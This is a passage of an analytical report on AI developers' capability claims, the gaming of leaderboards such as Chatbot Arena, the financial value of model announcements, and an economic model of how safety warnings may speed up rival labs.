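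Demis Hassabis said his company had held back because the organisers wanted AI results to wait until experts had verified them and the students had been applauded. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait for the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. A coordinator recalled a request to wait a week. It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI broke an agreement, but by grading its own work it gained two days as the only company with a gold-level score. OpenAI also published its proofs, and nobody has overturned the score. The claim was sound, although people who repeated it on the first day had only the company's own grading to rely on.

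### Leaderboards

Rankings are easier to game than proofs. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for Maverick, enough for second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release.

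LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model ranked on LMArena's site differed from the one it released, and changed its rules. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different tests. Because Meta had published the released model's files, anyone could compare it with the advertised one, and the discrepancy came out within days.

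In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Developers could test several versions this way and publish only the best result.

Choosing the highest-scoring version raises the reported score even if no version is better than another, because each score depends partly on luck. If the 27 versions were equally good and the votes measured each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above their true level. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

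They also found that large companies received far more data from the site. OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. To measure how much the data helped, the team trained a small model with different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test with no arena data, and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of its training data. Its score on a test of general knowledge did not improve, so it had learned to do well on this kind of test and was probably no more capable overall.

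LMArena disputed the findings. It said that any developer could test privately, that doing so helped companies choose the version people liked best, and that the gain from picking the best result was much smaller than the paper suggested. It also objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, had scored the training experiment. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that did well. This does not affect the experiment with identical copies, which anyone can repeat. LMArena's defence of private testing is reasonable when a company releases the version that won, but it does not cover Meta, which released a different one.

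### Which claims held up

Almost everything the developers presented was real. The software flaws in the published reports existed, and the Olympiad proofs and Erdős solutions were correct. Outsiders could check claims fastest when they didn't need the developer's help, because they could run Lean, read a repaired program or download a model. When the model was private, as with Mythos, the best substitute was an outside body with its own tests and access to the model.

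Developers exaggerated mostly in their comparisons. Weil compared his company's results with an incomplete list of what mathematicians knew, and Meta let buyers compare its rivals' products with a model that buyers could not get. It also remains uncertain how Mythos compares with Opus 4.6, because nobody has published how many serious flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with the same money and tools. A developer that wanted to overstate a model's power could therefore do so most safely by publishing real results from a private model and leaving the audience to guess how unusual they were. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt about Mythos by letting an outside tester run both models on the same code, with equal budgets, and publish the results.

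## What announcements are worth to investors and customers

If a developer leaves its audience to guess how unusual a model is, the developer benefits only if someone rewards a favourable guess. Investors and business customers are the most likely to do so, since they supply nearly all the money that frontier developers spend.

### Why developers need other people's money

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the company's amended S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Costs rose faster than revenue, mainly because Anthropic rented computing power on expensive short-term contracts, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.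 Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, it must record the notes as a larger liability, even though it pays out no cash.

OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had grown by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that the loss figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based compensation.

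| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI therefore needs outside money to pay its current bills, while Anthropic needs it to meet its spending commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But the company's amended filing lists commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and six times the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments,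 $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave quickly, whereas much of the computing bill is fixed by contract. The investment site Inter Capital described this as a race between customer revenue and computing costs. Some contracts can be ended early. Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Still, a company in this position has a strong incentive to keep investors and customers from concluding that it has fallen behind.

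### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the value of news with an event study, which compares what a share price did when the news came out with what it would probably have done otherwise. The researcher uses a quiet period before the event to estimate two numbers: α, the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β, the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The expected return on any day is α + β × the market's return, and the abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over an event window, a short run of days around the announcement.

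Take an invented company with an α of zero and a β of 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | +3.4% | +4.0% |
| After the announcement | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| Total | | | | +3.8% |

The announcement seems to have added 3.8% to the company's value, but shares also move for no visible reason. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5%, so a gain of 3.8% is unremarkable. An average gain of 3.8% across 29 separate announcements would be hard to dismiss as chance, because averaging shrinks the standard error to about 0.6%. Researchers therefore prefer to pool many announcements.

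The choice of window involves a compromise. A long window catches leaks and slow reactions, but it also catches more unrelated news.

### Shares and bonds around model releases

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied how share prices moved after 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for more than four hundred AI models, to measure weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then sorted listed companies into fifths by exposure, which they estimated from how closely each company's share price followed that growth. From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed fifth outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Shares reacted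 less to 36 releases by other developers.

Investors seem to learn something when a leading developer releases a model, but it is less clear that they learn it from the announcement. The exposed shares had already begun to outperform the others before the release date, possibly because of leaks or earlier product news. They also outperformed in weeks without any frontier release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% over all weeks. Most of the exposed companies are not AI developers. The advertising software company AppLovin had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia was also near the top, while the chipmaker AMD was near the bottom. The study is therefore better evidence of who else benefits from AI than of what OpenAI or Anthropic gains from a launch.

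Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. In theory, yields should rise if investors come to expect that AI will soon make everybody rich or kill everybody, because they would have less reason to save for the distant future. Nearly all the models in that study were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's files private. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to its trend. Around open releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. With all the releases pooled, the change was close to zero.

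Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, for example because open models let many more companies invest in AI of their own. Björkegren split the releases by the models' scores on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and by their distance from the best model of the day. Neither split explained the movements in yields, which makes it hard to interpret them as a response to capability signals.

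The result also rests on the assumption that developers choose release dates without regard to anything else that moves bond yields. With so many releases in under three years, the 31-day windows add up to about twice the number of trading days in the period, so almost any economic news fell close to some release. Björkegren's method allows for overlapping windows, but it can't fully remove the influence of other news.

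### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases produced much bigger market movements. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares them.

| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
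| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | No data | −1.8% |

R1 came close to the best American models in reasoning, but investors reacted mainly to its cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, when outside estimates for comparable American models ran from $79 million to $192 million. If good models could be trained that cheaply, developers might need far fewer of NVIDIA's chips. Anyone could download R1 and test what it could do, but the training cost came largely from DeepSeek's own account, which later analyses questioned. The claim investors reacted to most was therefore one of the hardest to check, although outsiders could more easily confirm that the model was cheap to run.

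Investors were apparently responding to more than the announcement of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, but prices moved mainly from the 24th, after people had seen how quickly users were adopting it and had read independent analyses.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was also near the frontier but came with no such claim about cost. Shares fell furthest at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, smaller Chinese developers that sell similar models and have few other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell by about 1%. A capability signal from one developer can evidently lower another's share price sharply, at least when the two sell similar models.

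The futures on Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to a direct market test of an American laboratory. These contracts, which traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, were bets on companies that had not yet listed, and Taboga warns that thin trading may make their prices unreliable. The figures are also raw price changes, with no expected return subtracted. Anthropic's contract fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, so its abnormal return would be slightly positive if it normally moves in line with that index. The July window also included company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptive and does not try to isolate the effect of either model.

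### Anthropic's COBOL claims

In early 2026 Anthropic promoted its coding agent, Claude Code, as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and insurers still depend on. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) compared the shares of eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, including IBM and Accenture, with those of seven software and infrastructure companies. Over three trading days centred on 24 February, the first group lost 6.39% relative to the second.

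Almost all of this loss came on the day CNBC covered the story, one day before the official event date. Gong also measured a window starting on the 24th, in which the loss was only 0.92%. A one-day error in dating the event would therefore have hidden most of the effect.

Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies in Gong's study lost 2.61%, although cheaper modernisation should have helped them, which suggests that something besides COBOL was moving prices. We also can't tell from the study whether Anthropic's announcements lowered software shares as a whole, because its benchmark consisted of software companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe. If the news had lowered software shares by 5% and the maintenance companies' shares by 11%, the method would have reported a fall of about 6% for the maintenance companies and none for the software companies.

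Even taken at face value, it measures harm to IBM's shareholders, not a gain to Anthropic's. Anthropic had no listed shares until November 2026. Parekh wrote in October that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June and that OpenAI was expected to follow in 2027. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but their models are one part of much larger businesses.

More fundamentally, developers normally announce and release a model together, so a share price responds to both at once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without making it available for the public to buy, which would have allowed a cleaner test if Anthropic had had a share price to observe and the leak had not revealed the model twelve days earlier. Testing the view that danger sells would also require separating warnings of danger from boasts about performance, which none of these studies does.

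### Anthropic's valuation and its revenue

Private funding rounds offer a cruder measure. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in late May. Over the same months its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion to $47 billion, according to The State of AI, a site that follows the industry. A valuation equals run-rate revenue multiplied by what investors will pay for each dollar of it, so the two causes can be separated:

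| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $20.50 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $852 billion | About $27 billion | About $32 |
| Moonshot AI, July 2026 | About $30 billion | About $0.3 billion | About $100 |

(The OpenAI revenue figure is four times what its second-quarter loss and margin imply. The Moonshot valuation is one that the company was reportedly seeking, according to Taboga, just after it released Kimi K3.)

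Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation grew about 2.5 times while its revenue grew about 3.4 times. Investors therefore paid roughly a quarter less for each dollar of revenue in May, even though the heavily publicised Mythos launch fell in between. Revenue growth is more than enough to account for the rise in valuation. OpenAI's investors also seem to have paid more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic's, though Anthropic has the stronger reputation for warning about its own products. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI has a much bigger consumer business and the figures come from slightly different dates.

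Signalling might still have raised the valuation indirectly by bringing in revenue, but the timing gives little support to this. Inter Capital puts the revenue run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion in late May. Most of the growth came before anybody could have bought Claude because of Mythos. The run-rate then rose by 57% by late May, whereas at the earlier pace it would have roughly doubled.

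The publicity may still have been valuable. Investors normally pay less per dollar of revenue as a fast-growing company gets bigger, and they might have paid even less without Mythos. At a run-rate of $47 billion, a reputation that persuaded investors to pay just $1 more per dollar of revenue would be worth $47 billion, yet the effect would be too small to detect in these figures. At least some analysts do take capability signals into account. Before Anthropic's listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company on several qualities, and a lead in published benchmarks counted towards the score for its "moat", or protection against competitors.

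The revenue figures themselves do not appear to have been exaggerated, since Anthropic's run-rate closely matched the revenue in its formal accounts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had warned in June that the two might differ. A run-rate of $47 billion implies $11.75 billion a quarter, and Anthropic reported $11.6 billion for the second quarter. The company also exceeded the revenue of $10.9 billion and operating profit of $559 million that it had told investors to expect for that quarter.

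OpenAI's figures have been less dependable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Exaggerating sales is riskier than exaggerating a private model's abilities, because the real sales figure eventually comes out.

Investors pay attention to revenue figures. After disappointing third-quarter revenue for Anthropic was reported in October, Mowshowitz estimated that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value, or about $40 billion at a valuation near $1 trillion.

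### What business customers respond to

PitchBook and Inter Capital estimate that businesses provide 80% to 85% of Anthropic's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on these customers, more than 1,000 of which spend over $1 million a year. Consumers provide much less of its revenue. Publicity can bring them in, as it did in March 2026, when downloads of the Claude app surged during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

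Business customers are also harder to impress for long. Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models, and that 70% of users bought from at least two providers. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so other buyers probably switch less. Still, a customer who can test two models on the same task has little need for either company's announcement. A dramatic claim may persuade a customer to try a model, but whether they keep paying depends on the results. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's revenue retention at 140%, which means that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending $140, even after counting those who left.

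Anthropic's third quarter is a fair test of how much a reputation for dangerously powerful models helps sell software, because it followed the Mythos announcement, the Glasswing expansion and the general release of Fable 5. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown, since revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Mowshowitz blamed customers' dislike of several recent Opus models, Fable's rules on retaining data, and the quality of OpenAI's competing Astra model. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million. The export-control order that interrupted access to Fable may have hurt sales too, so the slowdown can't all be attributed to customers' judgement of the models.

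OpenAI's sales recovered in the same quarter. The Information attributed the recovery to demand for its newer models and enterprise products, and 金融界 reported that OpenAI's business revenue had doubled and now made up more than half the total. Customers appear to have responded to the products within a few months, regardless of what the two companies said about them.

Businesses also pay for things other than capability. In a study that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Buyers were paying for reliability, for tools already connected to their systems, and for a supplier they could hold to a contract. They can learn little about any of these from a benchmark score. They might learn more from a developer's record of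 careful conduct, in which case restraint could attract a bank or a hospital for reasons unrelated to the model's capability.

Customers' loyalty to leading developers has limits. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use had grown almost fortyfold since January 2025. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

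Announcements can also attract more customers than a company can serve. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power. When a developer is short of chips, some of the demand its announcements create goes to competitors.

### Recruits

The effect on recruitment is mostly an inference from how the companies pay. Researchers receive part of their pay in shares, so anything that raises a developer's valuation makes its job offers more attractive at no immediate cash cost. A grant of shares worth $1 million when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion would have been worth about $2.5 million at $965 billion, ignoring the new shares issued in between. A rising valuation also gives current staff a reason to stay until their shares vest.

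A developer with a disappointing model may have to pay more to recruit researchers. After Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, Meta set out to hire researchers from its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Meta might have spent heavily on recruits even if Llama 4 had succeeded. But if a weak reputation adds even a fraction of that sum to the cost of hiring each senior researcher, a developer has good reason to care what researchers at other companies think of its models.

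## How a safety warning can speed up rivals

Competitors read the same announcements as investors, customers and recruits, and they may respond by working faster. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this mathematically. In the model, a developer finds proof that its system is dangerous and has to decide whether to publish it. Defenders would use the warning to protect themselves. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced systems, so a competitor would also see the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead, and might speed up its own research to catch up.

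In Ding's model, warnings can make an accident more likely even though every warning is true and everybody believes it. Critics who call the warnings marketing usually have a different concern, which is that they are exaggerated.

### The choices in the model

The developer privately learns whether its system has a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced, meaning the developer has a lead that the rival could still close. It can warn only if it has evidence of danger. The warning proves the danger but does not show whether the research is advanced.

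The rival can keep to its schedule or speed up, for example by starting a training run early. After a warning, its gain from speeding up is

v − c − h,

where v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the cost of doing so, and h is the extra expected cost of rushing once the danger is confirmed. Moving early is worth more if the developer is advanced (v_H) than if it is not (v_L). Speeding up therefore pays only if the rival thinks the probability that the developer is advanced is at least

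u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

In Ding's numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 6/10, or 60%.

A developer that warns receives a return b, which is the benefit it gets from the defenders' work plus any outside reward. It also pays a cost k for tasks such as independent checks and removing details that would help attackers. In the example, k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 and any other developer loses 1, because the advanced one has a more valuable lead. Ding calls these losses K_H and K_L.

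Tests reveal a danger in 20% of projects. Of these, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Without any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

### Why advanced developers warn less often

Suppose b is 4 and the rival never responds to warnings. Advanced and less advanced developers then warn at the same rate, and 70% of warnings come from advanced ones. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would do better to speed up.

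Now suppose the rival always speeds up after a warning. An advanced developer warns only if its cost k is below 1, which happens one time in twelve, while a less advanced developer warns if k is below 3, which happens three times in twelve. Only 44% of warnings then come from advanced developers, so the rival would do better to keep to its schedule.

The only stable outcome in which anyone warns lies between these two. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, which keeps just enough advanced developers silent that exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced ones. At that point the rival gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Ding proves the general result. If q, the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced developers, is no higher than u, the rival never speeds up. If q is higher, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability

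x = min{1, b/b†}, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

In the example, b† = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, and 4/6.6 is about 0.61.

A real company would not decide at random whether to speed up, but the developer may not know how much spare computing power its rival has or what else the rival could do with it. When Ding lets rivals differ in these costs, the probability of speeding up becomes the share of possible rivals that would find it worthwhile, and the main results hold with small changes.

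Advanced developers therefore stay silent more often than less advanced developers with the same evidence. In the example, if preparing a warning costs 3, a less advanced developer publishes it and an advanced one does not. As a result, the public gets the fewest warnings from the developers whose discoveries matter most to competitors, and sensible rivals give less weight to the warnings they do hear.

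Companies in other industries also disclose less when competition increases. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that pharmaceutical firms became 13% less likely to report their clinical trial results after regulators approved a competitor's drug. This is evidence that competition discourages disclosure, but it doesn't show that fear of pursuit by rivals is the reason. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) showed in theory that firms can be led to hide their intermediate discoveries when the reward for winning is very large. Frontier developers seem likely to face that temptation, because they spend tens of billions of dollars in the hope of winning a huge market.

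### A larger reward for warning

Raising b makes warnings more common, but it also makes pursuit more common. Ding compares a return of 4 with a return of 7:

| | b = 4 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn after finding a danger | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other developers that warn after finding a danger | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Probability that a warning comes from an advanced developer | 60.0% | 60.9% |
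| Probability that the rival speeds up after a warning | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The last row compares each case with one in which nobody can warn. Defenders' work after a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that rushes raises it by 4. At b = 4, the rival rushes after 60.6% of warnings, so an average warning changes the probability by −3 + 0.606 × 4, or about −0.6 points. At b = 7, the rival always rushes, so each warning adds 1 point. The totals are small because developers issue warnings in only 4.2% of projects in one case and 7.7% in the other.

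Someone who examined only the published warnings would hardly notice the difference. The warnings would all still be accurate, and the share from advanced developers would have risen by less than one percentage point. Ding concludes that an auditor also needs confidential records of the findings developers did not publish. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside laboratories could see such records.

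### Voluntary warnings and outside rewards

If a developer's only gain from warning is protection against an accident, its decision to warn is evidence that warning makes everybody safer. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference because it treats a choice as evidence of what the chooser expects to gain.

In the example, an accident would cost the developer 25. The defenders' work is therefore worth 25 × 0.03, or 0.75, to it, while a certain rush by the rival would add 25 × 0.04, or 1, to its expected accident losses. The developer also pays the cost of preparing the warning and may lose business to the rival. With no outside reward, it warns only if

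25 × (0.03 − 0.04x) ≥ k + its expected loss of business.

The right-hand side is almost never zero and cannot be negative, so the left-hand side must be positive. That requires 0.04x to be less than 0.03, so the defenders' work must reduce accident risk by more than the rival's response increases it. An outsider can reach this conclusion without knowing any of the numbers.

With an outside reward, the inference no longer holds, because the developer might publish a warning that increases the risk. Ding names publicity as one such reward, and a higher share price would have the same effect. The table shows how the example changes as the outside reward grows.

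| Outside reward | Total return b | Rival speeds up after | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 11% of warnings | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward for warning improves safety because the developer ignores the harm an accident would do to other people, and so would otherwise warn too rarely. But when the reward exceeds 1.725, the harm from the extra pursuit outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings, and above 4.2 the public would be safer if nobody could warn. If a developer has a large enough stake of its own in preventing accidents, it needs no reward, and even a small one increases the risk.

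When the reward for warning, b, is below 1 (the loss that pursuit causes a less advanced developer), the model has a second possible outcome in which everybody stays silent because the rival would treat any warning as proof of a big lead. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile because a less advanced developer has more to gain by breaking the silence, so the rival should infer that the first company to speak is probably not far ahead.

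The revealed-preference result depends on the developer sharing in the harm and judging it correctly. A company might warn to protect its own customers, even if the warning leads a rival to rush and endanger other people. It might also underestimate its rival's response.

Nobody has measured how much, if at all, outsiders reward a developer for a real warning, and no such reward is clearly visible in Anthropic's valuation. If the critics are right that calling a product dangerous helps sell it, a voluntary warning is weaker evidence that hearing it makes the public safer, even when every claim in it is accurate.

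### Telling defenders privately

A developer could instead give its evidence to defenders in confidence, so that the rival learns nothing. Ding adds this option to the case where b is 4, assuming that confidential reports reach fewer defenders and lower the accident probability by 2 points instead of 3.

Less advanced developers continue to warn publicly. Advanced developers that report do so publicly about two thirds of the time and confidentially otherwise. The rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%, and the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel. Only less advanced developers would then warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to pursue them.

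Ding assumes that both channels earn the same outside reward, which is unlikely if the reward is publicity. Suppose the reward of 3.25 goes only to public warnings. A public warning is then worth 4 and a confidential report 0.5, while an advanced developer loses an average of only 1.8 from the pursuit that a public warning provokes. Under Ding's conditions, nobody uses the confidential channel and accident risk does not change. A government that wanted developers to report confidentially would have to reward them in some other way or make reporting compulsory.

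The effect of compulsory reporting depends on who receives the reports. In the example, if a law made developers publish every dangerous finding, the rival would speed up every time, because 70% of the findings would come from advanced projects. The probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the law instead made developers report the same findings only to defenders, and defenders could use them just as well, the probability would fall by 0.6 points. Either law might also lead companies to run fewer tests, an effect these figures don't include.

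### When news of progress discourages a rival

News that a competitor is ahead can also lead a company to give up. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can prove it has made its first breakthrough without giving away the technology, as a carmaker might by filming a working prototype.

A firm without a breakthrough works less hard when it learns that its rival has one, whereas a firm that already has one works harder, because the two are now level and close to the finish. In the simplest version of the model, where both firms always know each other's progress and value present and future money equally, the equations imply that the firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30% and the firm with one raises its effort by about 75%.

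A firm therefore announces its breakthrough immediately only when research is hard and the other firm is likely to stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, neither firm announces. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm wants the other to announce first, because a firm that has announced learns of the other's success only when it is too late.

According to Ding, a 2026 version of this work by Kocourek and Kováč examines when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Ding also cites a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang, in which a rival learns from a firm's milestone both that the goal is achievable and that the rival is further behind. In their model, firms disclose a milestone when the news is more discouraging than encouraging to the rival.

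Whether a warning spurs or deters a rival depends on whether the rival thinks it can still catch up. Ding assumes that it can, which makes speeding up more valuable to the rival when the developer is advanced (v_H > v_L). If the lead were insurmountable, v_H would be lower than v_L and a warning from an advanced developer would discourage the rival, so advanced developers would be the most eager to warn.

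The largest AI developers have held only short leads over one another. GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview in government tests, came out about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI had little reason to give up. A start-up that could not afford the computing power to follow might well have given up, so the same announcement could speed up a large competitor and discourage a small one. A developer more worried about new entrants than about its nearest rival would therefore have a reason to publicise its progress.

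### OpenAI's security programme after Mythos

On 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending a programme for security specialists to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests about security. Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 US government cyber defenders the following week.

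OpenAI had started the programme two months before Mythos, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), although the timing of the April expansion looks like a response to Anthropic. It had also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work when the programme started, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it expanded the programme in April to prepare for more capable models of its own in the coming months. GPT-5.5 came out little more than a week later, which supports that explanation. On 7 May, OpenAI announced a version for security work in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Training a frontier model normally takes months, so the Mythos announcement is unlikely to have prompted GPT-5.5, although it could have affected the release date.

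Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. He would count a response as pursuit only if it came earlier than the rival had planned and advanced the rival's capabilities. Giving defenders wider access to a modified version of an existing model doesn't meet that standard and may have made an accident less likely.

The Mythos case also differs from the model because Anthropic published test results along with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone. If a warning in Ding's example revealed an advanced developer's progress outright, the rival would speed up every time, and advanced developers would warn after 8% of dangerous findings instead of 18%.

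OpenAI had issued its own cybersecurity warning in February, so it probably learned little about the danger from Anthropic's warning and more about Anthropic itself. A rival that privately agreed with Altman that the warning was marketing would not become much more cautious. If the confirmed danger made rushing worse for the rival by only 1 instead of 3, the threshold u would fall from 60% to 40%, and at b = 4 the rival would speed up after every warning.

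### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The evidence is clearer that OpenAI responds quickly to news of a competitor's progress. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that on 1 September the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and immediately set a new internal model to work on all the remaining ones. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. In a post quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Altman wrote that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

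About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity. The group that succeeded, made up of about 10,000 agents, took 88 hours to prove that a fluid that starts smoothly can, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A computer-checked version of the proof took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

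The rumour was wrong. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the problem without viscosity, which is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI acted without waiting for confirmation, perhaps because finding out for itself was cheap. Even $10 million would have been about 0.1% of its revenue that quarter.

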